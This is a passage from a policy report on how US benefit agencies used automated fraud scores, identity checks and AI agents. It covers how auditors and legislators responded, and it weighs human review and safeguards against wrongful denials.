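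The notice also has to reach people. Many of California's suspended claimants did not open the message in their online accounts for weeks, so an agency should also send a letter and a text message, and a reminder before the deadline. Harpool's cancelled order included a sensible timetable for interview notices: one within one business day of the application, another after five days if the interview had not happened, and a text before the state phoned.

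His order also contained a good rule for automatic denials. Missouri could not deny someone for missing an interview if its records showed that the person had made a reasonable attempt to get one. A reasonable attempt could be two calls that the system turned away, two waits of more than 15 minutes, a visit to an office or a booked appointment. The phone system already logged most of this, so the software could check for it before sending a denial.

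An explanation alone does not let a claimant challenge a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five points at which a challenge can fail: the person gets no reason, cannot see the evidence, has nowhere to appeal, faces a reviewer with no clear standards, or wins but gets no remedy. Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over automated decisions in several fields. Among the resolved cases, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence, and Stewart warns that the difference does not show that access caused the wins.

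The useful evidence for a benefit claim is usually a simple record, such as the wage report or address match that triggered the flag. The claimant needs to see that record and have a chance to correct it. Stewart also proposes letting people test a system with changed facts, for example to find out whether it would still flag a claim without the shared address. A thief could use the same test to design a false claim that the system wouldn't flag, so in high-risk cases Stewart would restrict it to licensed representatives.

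The reviewer must be able to consider new evidence and restore payment. The agency should also set a deadline for its own decision and resume weekly payments if it misses that deadline, unless there is strong evidence of a stolen identity. Otherwise, claimants bear the whole financial loss when the agency has too few reviewers.

When the claimant wins, the agency should pay everything it withheld, refund any penalties and remove the fraud label from its records. If the label stays, the next fraud score may flag the same person again.

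## Whether oversight caught up

An appeal corrects one person's claim, while an auditor, inspector or legislature can press the agency to fix the system for everyone. The table below shows the oversight lag, the time between a system's first use and the first audit, binding rule or remedy that addresses it. A remedy here means a change to the system that spares people it would otherwise have wrongly caught. Figures in brackets are months since first use.

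| System | First use | First public audit | First binding rule | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID.me in California | October 2020 | January 2021 (3) | July 2021 (9) | February 2022 (16) |
| California's fraud scores | December 2020 | January 2021 (1) | July 2021 (7) | January 2022 (13) |
| State unemployment chatbots | April 2020 | November 2025 (67) | No federal accuracy rule by December 2026 (80) | None known |
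| Michigan's MiDAS | October 2013 | February 2016 (28) | October 2015 (24) | August 2015 (22) |

The California audits are two reports by the State Auditor, and the rule is the state law that required EDD to report annually on its fraud tools. The remedies are ID.me's decision to let agencies drop face matching and EDD's adjustment of the scoring rules. The chatbot row starts with Texas's Larry. Ho and colleagues, academics with no power over any agency, appear to have made the first independent comparison of these chatbots.

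Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, after claimants had sued. That October, the US Labor Department told all states in Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-16 that they could not deny benefits based on a computer match without checking the facts. Michigan's auditor general reported on the system in February 2016.

By this measure, the crisis did not lengthen the lag. Auditors reached both Californian tools within about three months, compared with more than two years for MiDAS, which Michigan launched in ordinary times. The pandemic probably sped up the audits, because millions of people were waiting for money and legislators were hearing from them. But more people were harmed in the meantime. Michigan accused about 40,000 people of fraud over two years, while California stopped payment on at least 600,000 legitimate claims almost at once. An accusation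 of fraud generally left a person worse off than a stopped payment, though.

The chatbots also date from the crisis, and oversight took longest to reach them. A person who gets a wrong answer and never applies does not appear in any backlog or appeal. Four systems are too few to prove a pattern, but how visible the harm was explains these lags better than whether there was an emergency.

The short lags for California also depend on a generous definition of oversight. The January 2021 audits criticised how EDD managed its tools but did not measure how often the tools were wrong. A count showing that most flagged claims were legitimate came only in 2022. The 2021 law set no standard and required only reports, the first due in January 2023, more than two years after both tools came into use.

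### What California's overseers could compel

Overseers first complained that EDD had been too slow to fight fraud. The federal Labor Department's inspector general had warned about fraud in California in May 2020. In January 2021 State Auditor Elaine Howle wrote that EDD took about four months to automate a key anti-fraud measure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021). EDD had already suspended the 1.1 million claims by then, so her report did not cause the suspensions. But an agency criticized mainly for missing fraud has good reason to accept more false positives.

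In the first of the two audits, published on 26 January, Howle also recommended finding out by June why people could not verify their identity through ID.me (California State Auditor, 2021).

A state auditor can examine an agency's records and publish the findings, but cannot order the agency to change. EDD agreed to the recommendations but carried them out slowly. In March 2022, 14 months after the audits, a table from the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review listed 5 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented and 8 as in progress. The remaining 8, including the one on ID.me, were awaiting final clearance or review.

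Legislators turned several recommendations into legal duties. One bill required EDD to determine why claimants failed identity verification and to analyse why people telephoned, according to a summary from the California Legislature (2021). Another required EDD to notify claimants before disqualifying them for a false statement and to give them 3 to 10 days to reply. EDD had until September 2022 to change its forms and software, at an estimated cost of about $1 million. That is small compared with the weeks of benefits people lost in the suspensions. But the law covers disqualifications for false statements, so it might not have stopped EDD from holding payments while it checked identities.

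EDD's contracts with its vendors made the law on annual reports hard to carry out. In September 2022, EDD switched to checking whether ID.me met the federal standard for identity proofing, because its outside reviewer said the company had supplied too little information for a full assessment. On that basis, EDD called the process satisfactory, though a company can meet that standard and still turn away many honest people. EDD also planned to ask Thomson Reuters to change its contract terms to give the department access to everything it needed to evaluate the fraud scores.

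EDD did publish ID.me's own figures, covering October 2020 to December 2022:

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 4,098,292 | 52% |
| Tried and failed | 2,624,336 | 34% |
| Gave up | 1,097,133 | 14% |
| Total | 7,819,761 | 100% |

ID.me estimated that it had blocked 2,638,764 fraudsters, about 14,000 more than the number of people who tried and failed. Its count must therefore include at least that many people who gave up. The legislature had asked whether the tool worked and received an estimate from its supplier that nobody outside the company had tested.

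EDD's reports to the legislature also left out many disqualifications. A 2020 law required EDD to report how many workers it had disqualified, and EDD reported 705,000. In the same period, it disqualified 3.4 million claims under a single section of the unemployment code, which covers claims not made as the rules require, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2022). About 200,000 affected workers appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's decision 78 per cent of the time. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the same rate would not apply to the other 3.2 million claims, many of which were probably fraudulent. But legislators working from the lower figure had little reason to ask about those claims.

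In 2023 the auditor put EDD on a list of high-risk agencies, with progress checks every 18 months. InsuranceNewsNet's *Auditor slams California unemployment agency, calls it 'high-risk' due to pandemic-era fraud* reports that claimants won about half of the issues they appealed from 2017 to 2022. The auditor had found a similarly high rate nine years earlier. EDD replied that the count includes cases where the board only reduced a penalty and still found the claimant ineligible. That objection is fair, but it does not explain why the rate had hardly changed in nine years.

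### New York's missing data

New York's comptroller audited the state's unemployment insurance from January 2020 to March 2022. The Department of Labor refused to provide data that would have let auditors calculate improper payments exactly, and it was slow to answer other requests, according to the Central New York Business Journal. The auditors instead sampled 53 claimants and found that 18 may have received more than the legal maximum. They chose the claimants for risk, so this one-third rate does not apply to claimants in general.

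The New York State Comptroller had already criticised the computer system in 2015, and warnings about its age went back to 2010. In the summary of the new audit, the comptroller found that weak oversight of the system had made the department less able to manage risks in processing claims. The department had ten years' notice, which supports the view that it neglected the system before it had to act in haste.

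The comptroller faulted the department for not tracking certain ID.me figures, but the department must have had some of them, because the records it later released to NYCLU included the company's counts of people who failed or gave up between February and August 2021. The records also showed that waits for a human agent often exceeded an hour from May to August 2022. The public learned this in 2024, too late to help the people who had waited.

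When the comptroller's office followed up, the department had implemented two of the office's six recommendations, partly implemented three and not acted on one. It had begun collecting and analysing data to balance fraud protection against easy access. So the audit changed the department's behaviour, even though the comptroller could not force it to cooperate.

### Federal reviews and a rule with weak enforcement

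GAO can investigate and recommend, but it relies on Congress to add pressure. In June 2022, GAO put unemployment insurance on its High-Risk List. The Labor Department's estimate of improper payments had risen from 9.2 per cent of benefits in fiscal year 2020 to 18.9 per cent, or $78.1 billion, in 2021. GAO asked the department for a plan to transform the whole system, one of 21 open recommendations on unemployment insurance, according to Costa's testimony in *House Education & Labor Subcommittee Issues Statement From GAO Director Costa*.

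The department published the plan in April 2024, 22 months later. By December 2024, it described 47 of the 53 strategies as finished or in progress, a category that can include work barely begun. In April 2026, officials said they were reassessing the approach to fit the new administration's priorities. GAO still lists its recommendation as partially addressed.

The Labor Department's Office of Inspector General had a quicker effect. Its *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification Service* (31 March 2023) warned that face matching might shut out eligible people and expose their biometric data. The office had surveyed state agencies, found that 24 of 53 used contractors with face recognition, and then read the contracts.

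| Missing from the contract | States, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Whether the contractor compares a face with one photograph or with many | 18 |
| Requirements for storing data | 15 |
| Requirements for destroying data | 13 |
| Identity standards for face recognition | 10 |
| A way to audit or verify compliance | 6 |

A contractor may have protected the data even if its contract did not require it. Twenty-two of the 24 agencies told the inspector general that the contractors had reduced improper payments, though this was the agencies' own view. The federal officials in charge of the programme did not know of any state that had tested for bias.

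Oversight came closest to catching up in Oregon. After press reports about face recognition, Oregon paused the automated check and compared how often different groups completed it. The study found gaps between some groups but could not show what caused them. Oregon then contacted claimants, used what it learned to reduce the problem, and shared the results with other states. Its example shows that an agency can do this work without waiting for a federal order.

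The U.S. Department of Labor issued *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 22-21, Change 2* (2023) 27 days after the warning and 30 months after California began using ID.me. The letter required states that use face recognition to test it for bias and work with the supplier to fix any problems. It also required a non-digital way to prove identity that does not take substantially more time or effort.

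The department's letter is stricter about fraud than about false positives. States must keep their required fraud controls running at all times, including during mass unemployment, unless a statute allows them to stop. This requirement addresses the complaint that states had switched off checks in 2020. But the department only recommends that states record how many flagged claims turn out to be legitimate, and the letter's passage on bias testing sets no acceptable error rate. The department also tells states to stop payments quickly when a claimant misses the deadline to respond, although many claimants in California who had not responded turned out to be legitimate.

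Enforcement is the larger weakness. Federal guidance says a state must accept an application before checking identity, so that anyone who fails the check gets a decision they can appeal. In late 2022 nine states checked identity first, according to Route Fifty's *Some States May Be Barring the Door to Unemployment Benefits*. Michele Evermore, a former official in the department's unemployment office, called this a violation of one of the programme's few core requirements. She knew of no state that had lost its administrative funding. By 2024 more agencies were checking identity first.

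Some states were receiving hundreds of applications a day that obviously came from bots, and they asked Evermore whether they owed each bot a formal decision. A state could handle the volume and still protect real applicants by storing every application and sending an automatic notice that explains how to reach a person to dispute it.

The department has since found a milder way to put pressure on states. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 10-26* (2026) requires a state that wants the department's free identity service to first pass a review of its due process and agree to correct any problems within 12 months or on an agreed schedule. Twenty-two states were already using an earlier version of the service, and another 25, including California and New York, had until 30 September 2026 to join. A state may take the threat of being denied the service more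 seriously than the threat of losing all its funding, because the department could plausibly deny it the service.

### The billion dollars Congress took back

In March 2021 Congress gave the Labor Department $2 billion to prevent fraud, widen access and speed up payments. By April 2023 the department had announced grant rounds worth up to $800 million, including $140 million for fraud prevention and recovery, $260 million for fairer access and $200 million for improvements that visiting teams of experts had recommended. The remaining $200 million came with the letter that required bias tests.

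On 3 June 2023, five weeks after that letter, Congress rescinded $1 billion of the money the department had not yet committed. This was half of the original sum, and the cut came a year after GAO had called for transforming the system.

Congress had a reasonable case, since the pandemic programmes had ended and the department had had more than two years to commit the money. But benefit systems take longer than that to replace. In November 2022 New York's labour department said it was halfway through a four-year modernisation plan. Emergency money that expires with the crisis is better suited to buying a finished product, such as an identity check, than to the slower work of rebuilding a claims system or training people to hear appeals.

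### Rules written since

In March 2024 the White House budget office issued the first general rules for AI in federal agencies, in memo M-24-10. The rules covered AI used to make decisions about benefits, detect fraud and run biometric checks for access to services. Agencies had to test these systems in realistic conditions, look for disparities between groups, notify people of adverse decisions and offer human review where practicable. The deadline to comply or stop using the systems was December 2024, though agencies could ask for more time.

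A new administration replaced the memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which gave agencies a year to comply. For "high-impact" AI, the new memo still requires testing before launch, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, but it drops the separate duties to look for disparities and to notify people of adverse decisions.

Both memos let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement that would unacceptably impede critical operations. An official with millions of unpaid claims could honestly make that argument, so the waiver is easiest to justify when the safeguard matters most. The officer has to explain each waiver in writing and report it to the budget office, which at least leaves a record for auditors. A waiver that expired after 60 days would be safer, because the agency would have to defend it again after the first rush.

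Neither memo binds the states. The current one should cover Login.gov's face matching, which a federal agency runs, but not a state's contract with ID.me or a state's chatbot. The US Department of Agriculture has more influence over SNAP, and its January 2024 guidance deals with automation in food assistance. Federal law also reserves SNAP eligibility decisions for civil servants, but Missouri's software still denied people who could not get an interview.

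New York adopted stronger rules and then weakened them. In December 2024, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law requiring state agencies to assess the impact of automated decision systems regularly and to keep people in charge of decisions about benefits. Amendments two months later reduced it largely to an inventory of the state's AI systems and disclosure of software used in employment decisions. New Yorkers could have learned from such an inventory that the state used ID.me, but not how many people ID.me turned away.

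The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk. Suppliers will have to manage risks, document the software and design it for human oversight. Public authorities will have to assess the software's effect on fundamental rights before first use, and people will have a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027.

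The Act would probably cover a fraud score that stops a benefit. But its high-risk biometric category excludes face checks that only confirm a person is who they claim to be, which is the main step in ID.me's process. A European agency could therefore introduce a similar check under fewer duties than a fraud score would carry, even though a failed check can also leave an eligible person without money.

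| Rule | In force in December 2026? | What it would add to the safeguards of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor Department letter of April 2023 | Yes, for state unemployment agencies | Bias tests for face matching and a non-digital route |
| Federal AI memo of April 2025 | Yes, for federal agencies | Nothing for systems that states run |
| New York's amended law | Yes, for state agencies | Public knowledge of which AI systems exist |
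| EU duties for benefit decisions | No, from December 2027 | Risk controls, rights assessments and explanations |
| EU disclosure duty for chatbots | Yes, since August 2026 | Notice that the user is talking to a machine |

The 2023 letter has no expiry date. In March 2026 the Labor Department reminded states of the non-digital option but did not mention the bias tests. No rule in the table requires an American state to measure how many eligible people its software blocks, or to stop using the software if the number is too high.

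### Late success or reports without power

People who think oversight worked can point to real changes. Auditors examined California's tools within months, the state adjusted its fraud scores within 13 months, and the inspector general obtained a national rule in under four weeks. New York acted at least partly on five of the comptroller's six recommendations. Accurate audits also take some time because auditors need evidence. An inspector who condemned face matching in November 2020 would have had very little data, and a hasty ban could have let in more thieves.

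The opposing view is that overseers wrote reports and agencies decided whether to act on them. New York withheld data from its auditors without any evident penalty. More states began requiring an identity check before the application after federal officials had said they could not. The Legislative Analyst's Office urged lawmakers not to fund EDD's anti-fraud tools, as Beam (2022) reported for the Associated Press, but EDD was still using them in 2024. GAO's main recommendation has been open for four and a half years, and a change of government put the plan responding to it under review.

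Each side is right about a different kind of change. Overseers were fairly good at getting agencies to add a procedure, such as another way to prove identity, a notice or an annual report, but much worse at getting them to find out how many people the system had wrongly stopped. It is hard to judge a procedure without that number. Lawsuits are unlikely to produce it because, as Ho and colleagues point out, a few plaintiffs cannot check systems that decide millions of claims.

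Overseers have also spent longer trying to recover lost money than trying to restore lost benefits. In June 2026 the inspector general urged a financial institution to freeze prepaid cards linked to fraudulent pandemic claims, according to the Department of Labor OIG's *U.S. Department of Labor, Office of Inspector General Flags Millions in UI* (2026). Recovering that money is worthwhile, and after so many years few of the cards are likely to belong to people who rely on them for current benefits. But no federal office has made a comparable effort to find eligible people who failed an identity check or gave up in 2020 and 2021 and may still be owed money.

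## What AI agents change in public programmes

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can act with some autonomy, for example by reading a file, updating a case or sending a notice. In late 2026, most of the AI that American states describe using in benefit programmes only flags a likely mistake or drafts a decision, and a member of staff takes the next step. But the newer tools combine more steps than the old ones, and states are buying them under deadline pressure similar to that of 2020.

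### From predictions to draft rulings

Wisconsin's unemployment model of 2020 was an early decision aid. The head of the state's unemployment division said it "taught itself all of the eligibility rules" from four million claims that staff had already decided, which overstates what such a model learns. It finds which features of past claims went with approval, so it can predict decisions well without containing any rule, and it would keep predicting the old result after legislators changed the law. The tool's contribution may also have been smaller than the division head's account suggests. It lifted 169,257 holds in about six months, which Ho and colleagues roughly estimate at 22.5 per cent of all holds removed in that time.

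In Georgia, a bot compares SNAP renewal forms with the state's records and marks mismatches for staff. The error rate in the cases it prepared was less than a quarter of the rate in the full sample, but it mostly handled simple cases, so the bot may explain little of the difference.

Earlier automated decision systems worked mainly with data in fixed fields. A language model can also read a letter or a hearing transcript, and Nevada is using one for unemployment appeals. A referee holds a hearing and then has 30 days to write a decision. The system, which Google runs, reads the hearing record, looks up Nevada law and drafts a ruling for the referee to approve. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) reports that the state wanted the system because appeals had piled up and few people know enough law to hear them. Nevada's own account, *NV Artificial Intelligence*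 (NASCIO, 2025), stresses that the tool supports referees and does not replace them.

Nevada officials approved the contract in August 2024 and were still preparing to launch the system in March 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. When staff tried it on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents. Christopher Sewell, who runs the state's employment department, said his staff had fixed both faults, but that training it to rule accurately was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The pandemic backlog had subsided by then, so the delay did little harm. During a surge, the state would have had a strong reason to launch before fixing the faults.

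The contract requires state workers to judge at least 90 per cent of the system's decisions correct. That target is hard to interpret without knowing how often appeals succeed. If referees upheld the agency in 85 per cent of cases, a program that always upheld it would match them 85 per cent of the time and get every successful appeal wrong. Testing against old appeals also has the same weakness as Wisconsin's test, which treated past decisions as correct.

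The time savings are uneven too. The system produces a ruling in five minutes, and the referee's review adds 10 to 30 minutes. A decision that used to take three hours would take about half an hour, but one that used to take ten minutes would take longer. An opinion article in The Nevada Independent raises the same objection. But the review is more credible here than in most programmes because the referee has already heard the evidence. State senator Skip Daly worries about what happens later: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

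### Tools that look for payment errors

In food assistance, states use AI mainly to find cases where they might pay the wrong amount. Michigan's system, MiCARA, reads a case before approval and flags inconsistencies for an eligibility specialist. It runs on a Google AI platform, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators that staff could review relatively few cases by hand, but the tool could scan every one.

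Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes similar projects in three other states. Kansas has gone further and now uses software to decide some unemployment insurance claims, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026).

| State and programme | What the software does | What staff do | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, SNAP | Flags possible errors before approval | Make every eligibility decision | 17,500 reviews and $150,000 in potential errors in three months |
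| Nevada, SNAP | Scores cases by risk of error | Check the riskiest first | $130,000 a month in overpayments found in the first two months |
| West Virginia, SNAP | Same product as Nevada | Make the decisions | Full operation expected in early 2027 |
| Florida, SNAP | Machine learning to reduce errors | Not described | Legislators approved $4 million |
| Nevada, unemployment appeals | Drafts rulings | Approve or reject each draft | 90 per cent accuracy required |
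| Kansas, unemployment claims | Decides some claims | Handle cases that need judgement | New staff train for two weeks instead of eight |

Most of these results describe money or time. Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool wrongly flags a case. Nevada says its food assistance tool has not caused any wrongful denials or delays, but does not explain how it checked. The savings figure comes from the supplier, SAS, which also notes that Nevada's error rates have historically been well below the national average. The same product may perform differently in a state with more errors and less orderly records.

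Knezek told the senators that the tool would find likely payment errors and also the cases "most likely for fraud". Most payment errors are unintentional, and Michigan has particular reason to distinguish them from fraud because its MiDAS system treated mismatched records as fraud. In July 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan requested records about the new tool. In its letter, *AI SNAP Benefits FOIA* (2026), it complained that there was little public discussion before the state adopted the tool. The health department says applicants know that it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes", but most people would not understand from that description that AI was reading their file.

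### How agents differ from the tools of 2020

A fraud-scoring system turns data into a number. An agent could read a claimant's letter about a late payment from an old employer, find that employer in the wage records, work out which weeks the money covers, recalculate the benefit and send a demand for repayment. Each step relies on the one before. If the agent gets each of the five steps right 98 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole chain right only 90 per cent of the time. With ten steps, the figure falls to 82 per cent. A good agent may do better by correcting its earlier mistakes, but an agency that tests each step separately can badly overestimate how often the final decision is right.

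AI agents can read free text, which is a real advantage for claimants. For example, they can take account of a note explaining that two brothers share a bank account, which a score cannot. But an agent can also misread the note, and an impostor can write a convincing one.

Agents also remove the staffing limit that constrained agencies in 2020. California's recruits needed six months to learn to process claims, while an agency can run more copies of an agent as soon as it has the computing power. This would help agencies work through a backlog much faster, but it also removes the limit that staff shortages placed on how many wrong decisions they could make in a day.

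Copies of one agent are likely to misunderstand a rule in the same way, whereas human adjudicators' misunderstandings vary. If an agent handles 5,000 cases a day and misreads a type of pay stub that appears in 2 per cent of them, it makes 100 wrong decisions a day, or about 2,000 before a monthly review. MiDAS showed that ordinary software can repeat an error on this scale. Agents extend the risk to work that used to require a person's judgement, and their mistakes are harder to predict than those of a fixed formula.

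Errors that an agent repeats across many cases are easier to correct once someone finds them. If an agent misreads one kind of pay stub, and the agency has kept good records of what the agent read and did, it can search for every case with that kind of pay stub and correct them together. Finding everyone whom one poorly trained adjudicator misjudged takes much more work.

### Deadlines that act like an emergency

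The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of 2025, gives states a strong financial reason to automate food assistance (SNAP). The federal government has always paid for SNAP benefits in full. Under the new law, most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost of benefits, depending on the rate. The national rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025. According to a Brookings analysis that Blake cites, 35 states could owe money based on that year's figures.

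The charges start on 1 October 2027, according to the Michigan House Oversight Subcommittee on State & Local Assistance Programs' *Michigan Food Stamps Report* (2026). Michigan's SNAP payment error rate rose from 9.53 per cent in 2024 to 9.89 per cent in 2025, and the state could owe $300 million a year, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*.

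The AI tool has barely begun to reduce that bill. If $300 million is a tenth of the state's benefits, Michigan pays out about $3 billion a year and would have to prevent almost $120 million in errors to get its error rate below 6 per cent. The tool found $150,000 in errors in its first three months. Even if each of those errors would otherwise have recurred every month for a year, that pace would prevent only about $7 million a year. Michigan therefore has good reason to expand the tool quickly, whether or not it knows how often its flags are wrong.

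The error rate also counts only overpayments and underpayments to households on the programme, not wrongful refusals of eligible people. A state could therefore lower its rate by demanding more proof and turning away anyone who cannot supply it. A tool tuned to reduce this rate may push staff to do the same, because refusing a doubtful case can never count as a payment error.

SNAP enrolment fell by more than 13 per cent in 12 months, much faster than the government had estimated, according to PBS News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026). New work requirements and other parts of the same law were taking effect at the time. Some of those who left no longer qualified, but enrolment figures cannot show how many of the others were still eligible.

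Medicaid's deadline is earlier, as the same law requires states to start enforcing work requirements for many adults by January 2027. Employees with wage records will be the easiest to check. Freelancers usually have no such records, a problem that also affected Pandemic Unemployment Assistance. An agent that can read invoices and timesheets in any format could save them a lot of trouble, but a system that automatically ends coverage when a document is missing could repeat the procedural coverage losses of 2023 and 2024.

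Many states will add these checks to systems that already make mistakes. At least 25 have hired Deloitte to build or run the software that controls access to benefits such as Medicaid, according to KFF Health News' *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*. In Michigan, the system wrongly refused coverage to some people with disabilities and put others on more limited plans.

Agencies also have too few staff. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, reports that jobs deciding eligibility had some of the highest vacancy rates in state and local government after the pandemic. It doubts that AI will make up for the shortage. An earlier modernisation in Indiana replaced caseworker interviews with online forms and a call centre. Denials rose by 50 per cent, and the remaining caseworkers had to correct the mistakes.

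Unlike the pressures of March 2020, these came with dates that states knew long in advance. An agency that started when the law passed in July 2025 had 18 months before the Medicaid deadline and nearly 27 before the first SNAP charges. That was enough time for a serious test, even if not for a complete rebuild; Kansas spent 29 months replacing its unemployment system. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) also reported that Congressman Maxwell Frost and six colleagues accepted that Florida had to act urgently, but objected to its spending $4 million on "relatively unproven technology".

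### Can a person check every decision?

States usually answer concerns about these tools by promising a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the AI's work before it takes effect. In October 2026, an official at the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, said the government could no longer afford such reviews.

Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security, told a conference in Washington that he thought keeping a human in the AI loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted agents to do the work and then report back. He was talking about agents in general, not about benefit decisions.

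Rojas also proposed that agents have "minimal privileges, minimal role", and run without a person only where the agency has a good framework for managing risk, has analysed its networks and has isolated its sensitive systems. The agency would monitor the agents continuously. He favoured regulating AI companies, citing railways and nuclear energy as precedents.

These sensible security measures would help stop an agent from opening files it does not need, or limit the damage if an attacker took control of it. They would not reveal that an agent with permission to deny claims was denying the wrong ones, because from a security point of view it would be working normally.

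Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed with Rojas and wanted to keep people in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because the adult remains responsible for what happens. Other officials at the conference took positions between the two. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models and monitors them continuously. Joe Croghan of the National Institutes of Health said his agency was building rules for data and spending into the system it uses to deploy AI.

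Rojas's cost argument is strong against reviewing every decision, but much weaker against reviewing only the refusals, which leave someone without money. Suppose software proposes 10,000 benefit decisions a week, and 3,000 of them are refusals. At ten minutes each, checking every decision would take 1,667 hours, or about 42 full-time staff, while checking only the refusals would take 500 hours, or about 13 staff.

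A reviewer may approve the software's decisions without really checking them. A former Labor Department official quoted by Ho and colleagues found it "a little bit concerning" that a worker under pressure to clear a backlog might just tick a box. Staff can also trust software too little, as in Connecticut, where they repeated the bot's work. An agency can tell which is happening by recording how often reviewers change the software's decisions and whether those changes were right. If reviewers almost never change a decision, either the software is very accurate or they aren't reading the files.

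### When claimants use agents too

Members of the public can use AI to write applications, complaints and appeals. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for government services that this had overloaded. They use "agent" broadly, to include ordinary chatbots that can search the web.

The researchers chose 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, courts and taxes. For each combination, they asked a language model with web search to name services that might be affected, which produced 2,288 candidates. Language models then researched and reviewed the candidates, and a person made the final choice. A candidate qualified if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. In total, 84 candidates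 from 11 of the 12 countries qualified, nine of them in benefits and social protection.

In 87 per cent of the cases, AI had made it easy to write sophisticated legal text, and people handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Requests became longer or more complex in 90 per cent of cases and more numerous in 60 per cent. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attributed much of a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to AI, and some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

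The study cannot show how common these surges are or how much AI contributed to them. It includes only positive cases. Just 25 of them have figures on volume over time, and some of those increases began before ChatGPT existed. Officials with a backlog may also find it convenient to blame AI. But the method would miss surges that nobody had publicly linked to AI, particularly where people fill in short forms and AI-assisted answers look like any others.

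Governments had responded in 56 per cent of the cases. They introduced their own AI tools in 21 cases, made small changes to the service in 13 and added hurdles in 14, though these groups may overlap. Hurdles include fees, limits on requests and in-person appointments. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that hurdles are the fastest response and would probably stop most surges, but that they deter poorer people and those with weaker digital skills more than others. Hiring staff or redesigning a service takes too long once a surge has begun, so an unprepared government is likely to choose hurdles.

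American unemployment agencies did much the same in 2020, when they added identity checks. The researchers count identity verification as a hurdle but also recommend digital identity as a way to prepare for surges. These positions are compatible if the identity system also makes applying easier by filling in information the government already holds, but the checks that states bought in 2020 mostly added a step.

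A surge of AI-written appeals may also be justified. When California disqualified millions of unemployment claims, few workers appealed, but most of those who did won. If AI had helped more people appeal, the appeals board would have had far more work, but some of those people would have recovered benefits they were owed. If the agency had responded with a fee or a stricter form, fewer of its errors would have been reviewed.

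### Using agents to find wrongful denials

AI agents could also make safeguards faster. When an agency lacks the staff to reread every denial, an agent can do it and pass the doubtful ones to a person. Food assistance clearly needs this, because federal reviewers have faulted many of its denials.

Suppose a state refuses 10,000 people and 2,000 of the refusals are wrong. An agent reads all 10,000 refusals, catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones and mistakenly flags 10 per cent of the correct ones.

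| | Flagged for staff | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Correct refusals | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |

Staff would read 2,200 files and find 1,400 people the state owed benefits, compared with about 440 if they had picked the files at random. The agent in this example is fairly inaccurate, but its false alarms only waste staff time, whereas a false alarm from a fraud score can lead to someone losing their income. The 600 people it missed would still need a working appeal, and the agency should not treat the lack of a flag as evidence against them.

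An agent could also check whether the file supports the stated reason for a refusal. Ordinary software could do this for Missouri's missed interviews, because the phone system logged many of the attempted calls. An agent would be more useful where the evidence is in a caseworker's notes or a letter.

Agents could also improve notices by naming the disputed fact, such as two different addresses for the claimant, and listing the documents that would settle it. The main danger is that an agent gives a wrong reason in clear, confident prose, much as Indiana's chatbot once misstated the state's earnings rule. The agency can reduce that risk by having the agent choose from approved wording and by automatically checking each date and amount against the case file.

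The evidence for these uses is mostly indirect. Michigan's tool shows that an agency can have AI read thousands of food assistance cases before approval, but not how accurately it reads them. Nevada's shows that AI can draft rulings from hearing records, though getting the law right took longer than officials expected. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments already use AI to screen applications, draft standard letters and decide routine cases. They consider government work well suited to agents because its rules are usually written down, but say that testing agents on such work remains difficult.

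Money may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. Michigan checks cases before it pays because payment errors could cost it $300 million a year. The new law charges a state nothing for refusing an eligible household, so a tool that finds wrongful denials would add to the state's costs without reducing what it owes under the law.

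## Preparing agents and safeguards before an emergency

An agency that expects to use AI agents in its next surge of claims has to do most of the safety work before the surge starts. Once claims arrive faster than staff can clear them, nobody is free to check test cases or train newcomers. Some governments already prepare for emergencies with staffing plans or contracts signed in advance, and both have had mixed results.

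### Plans and contracts that already exist

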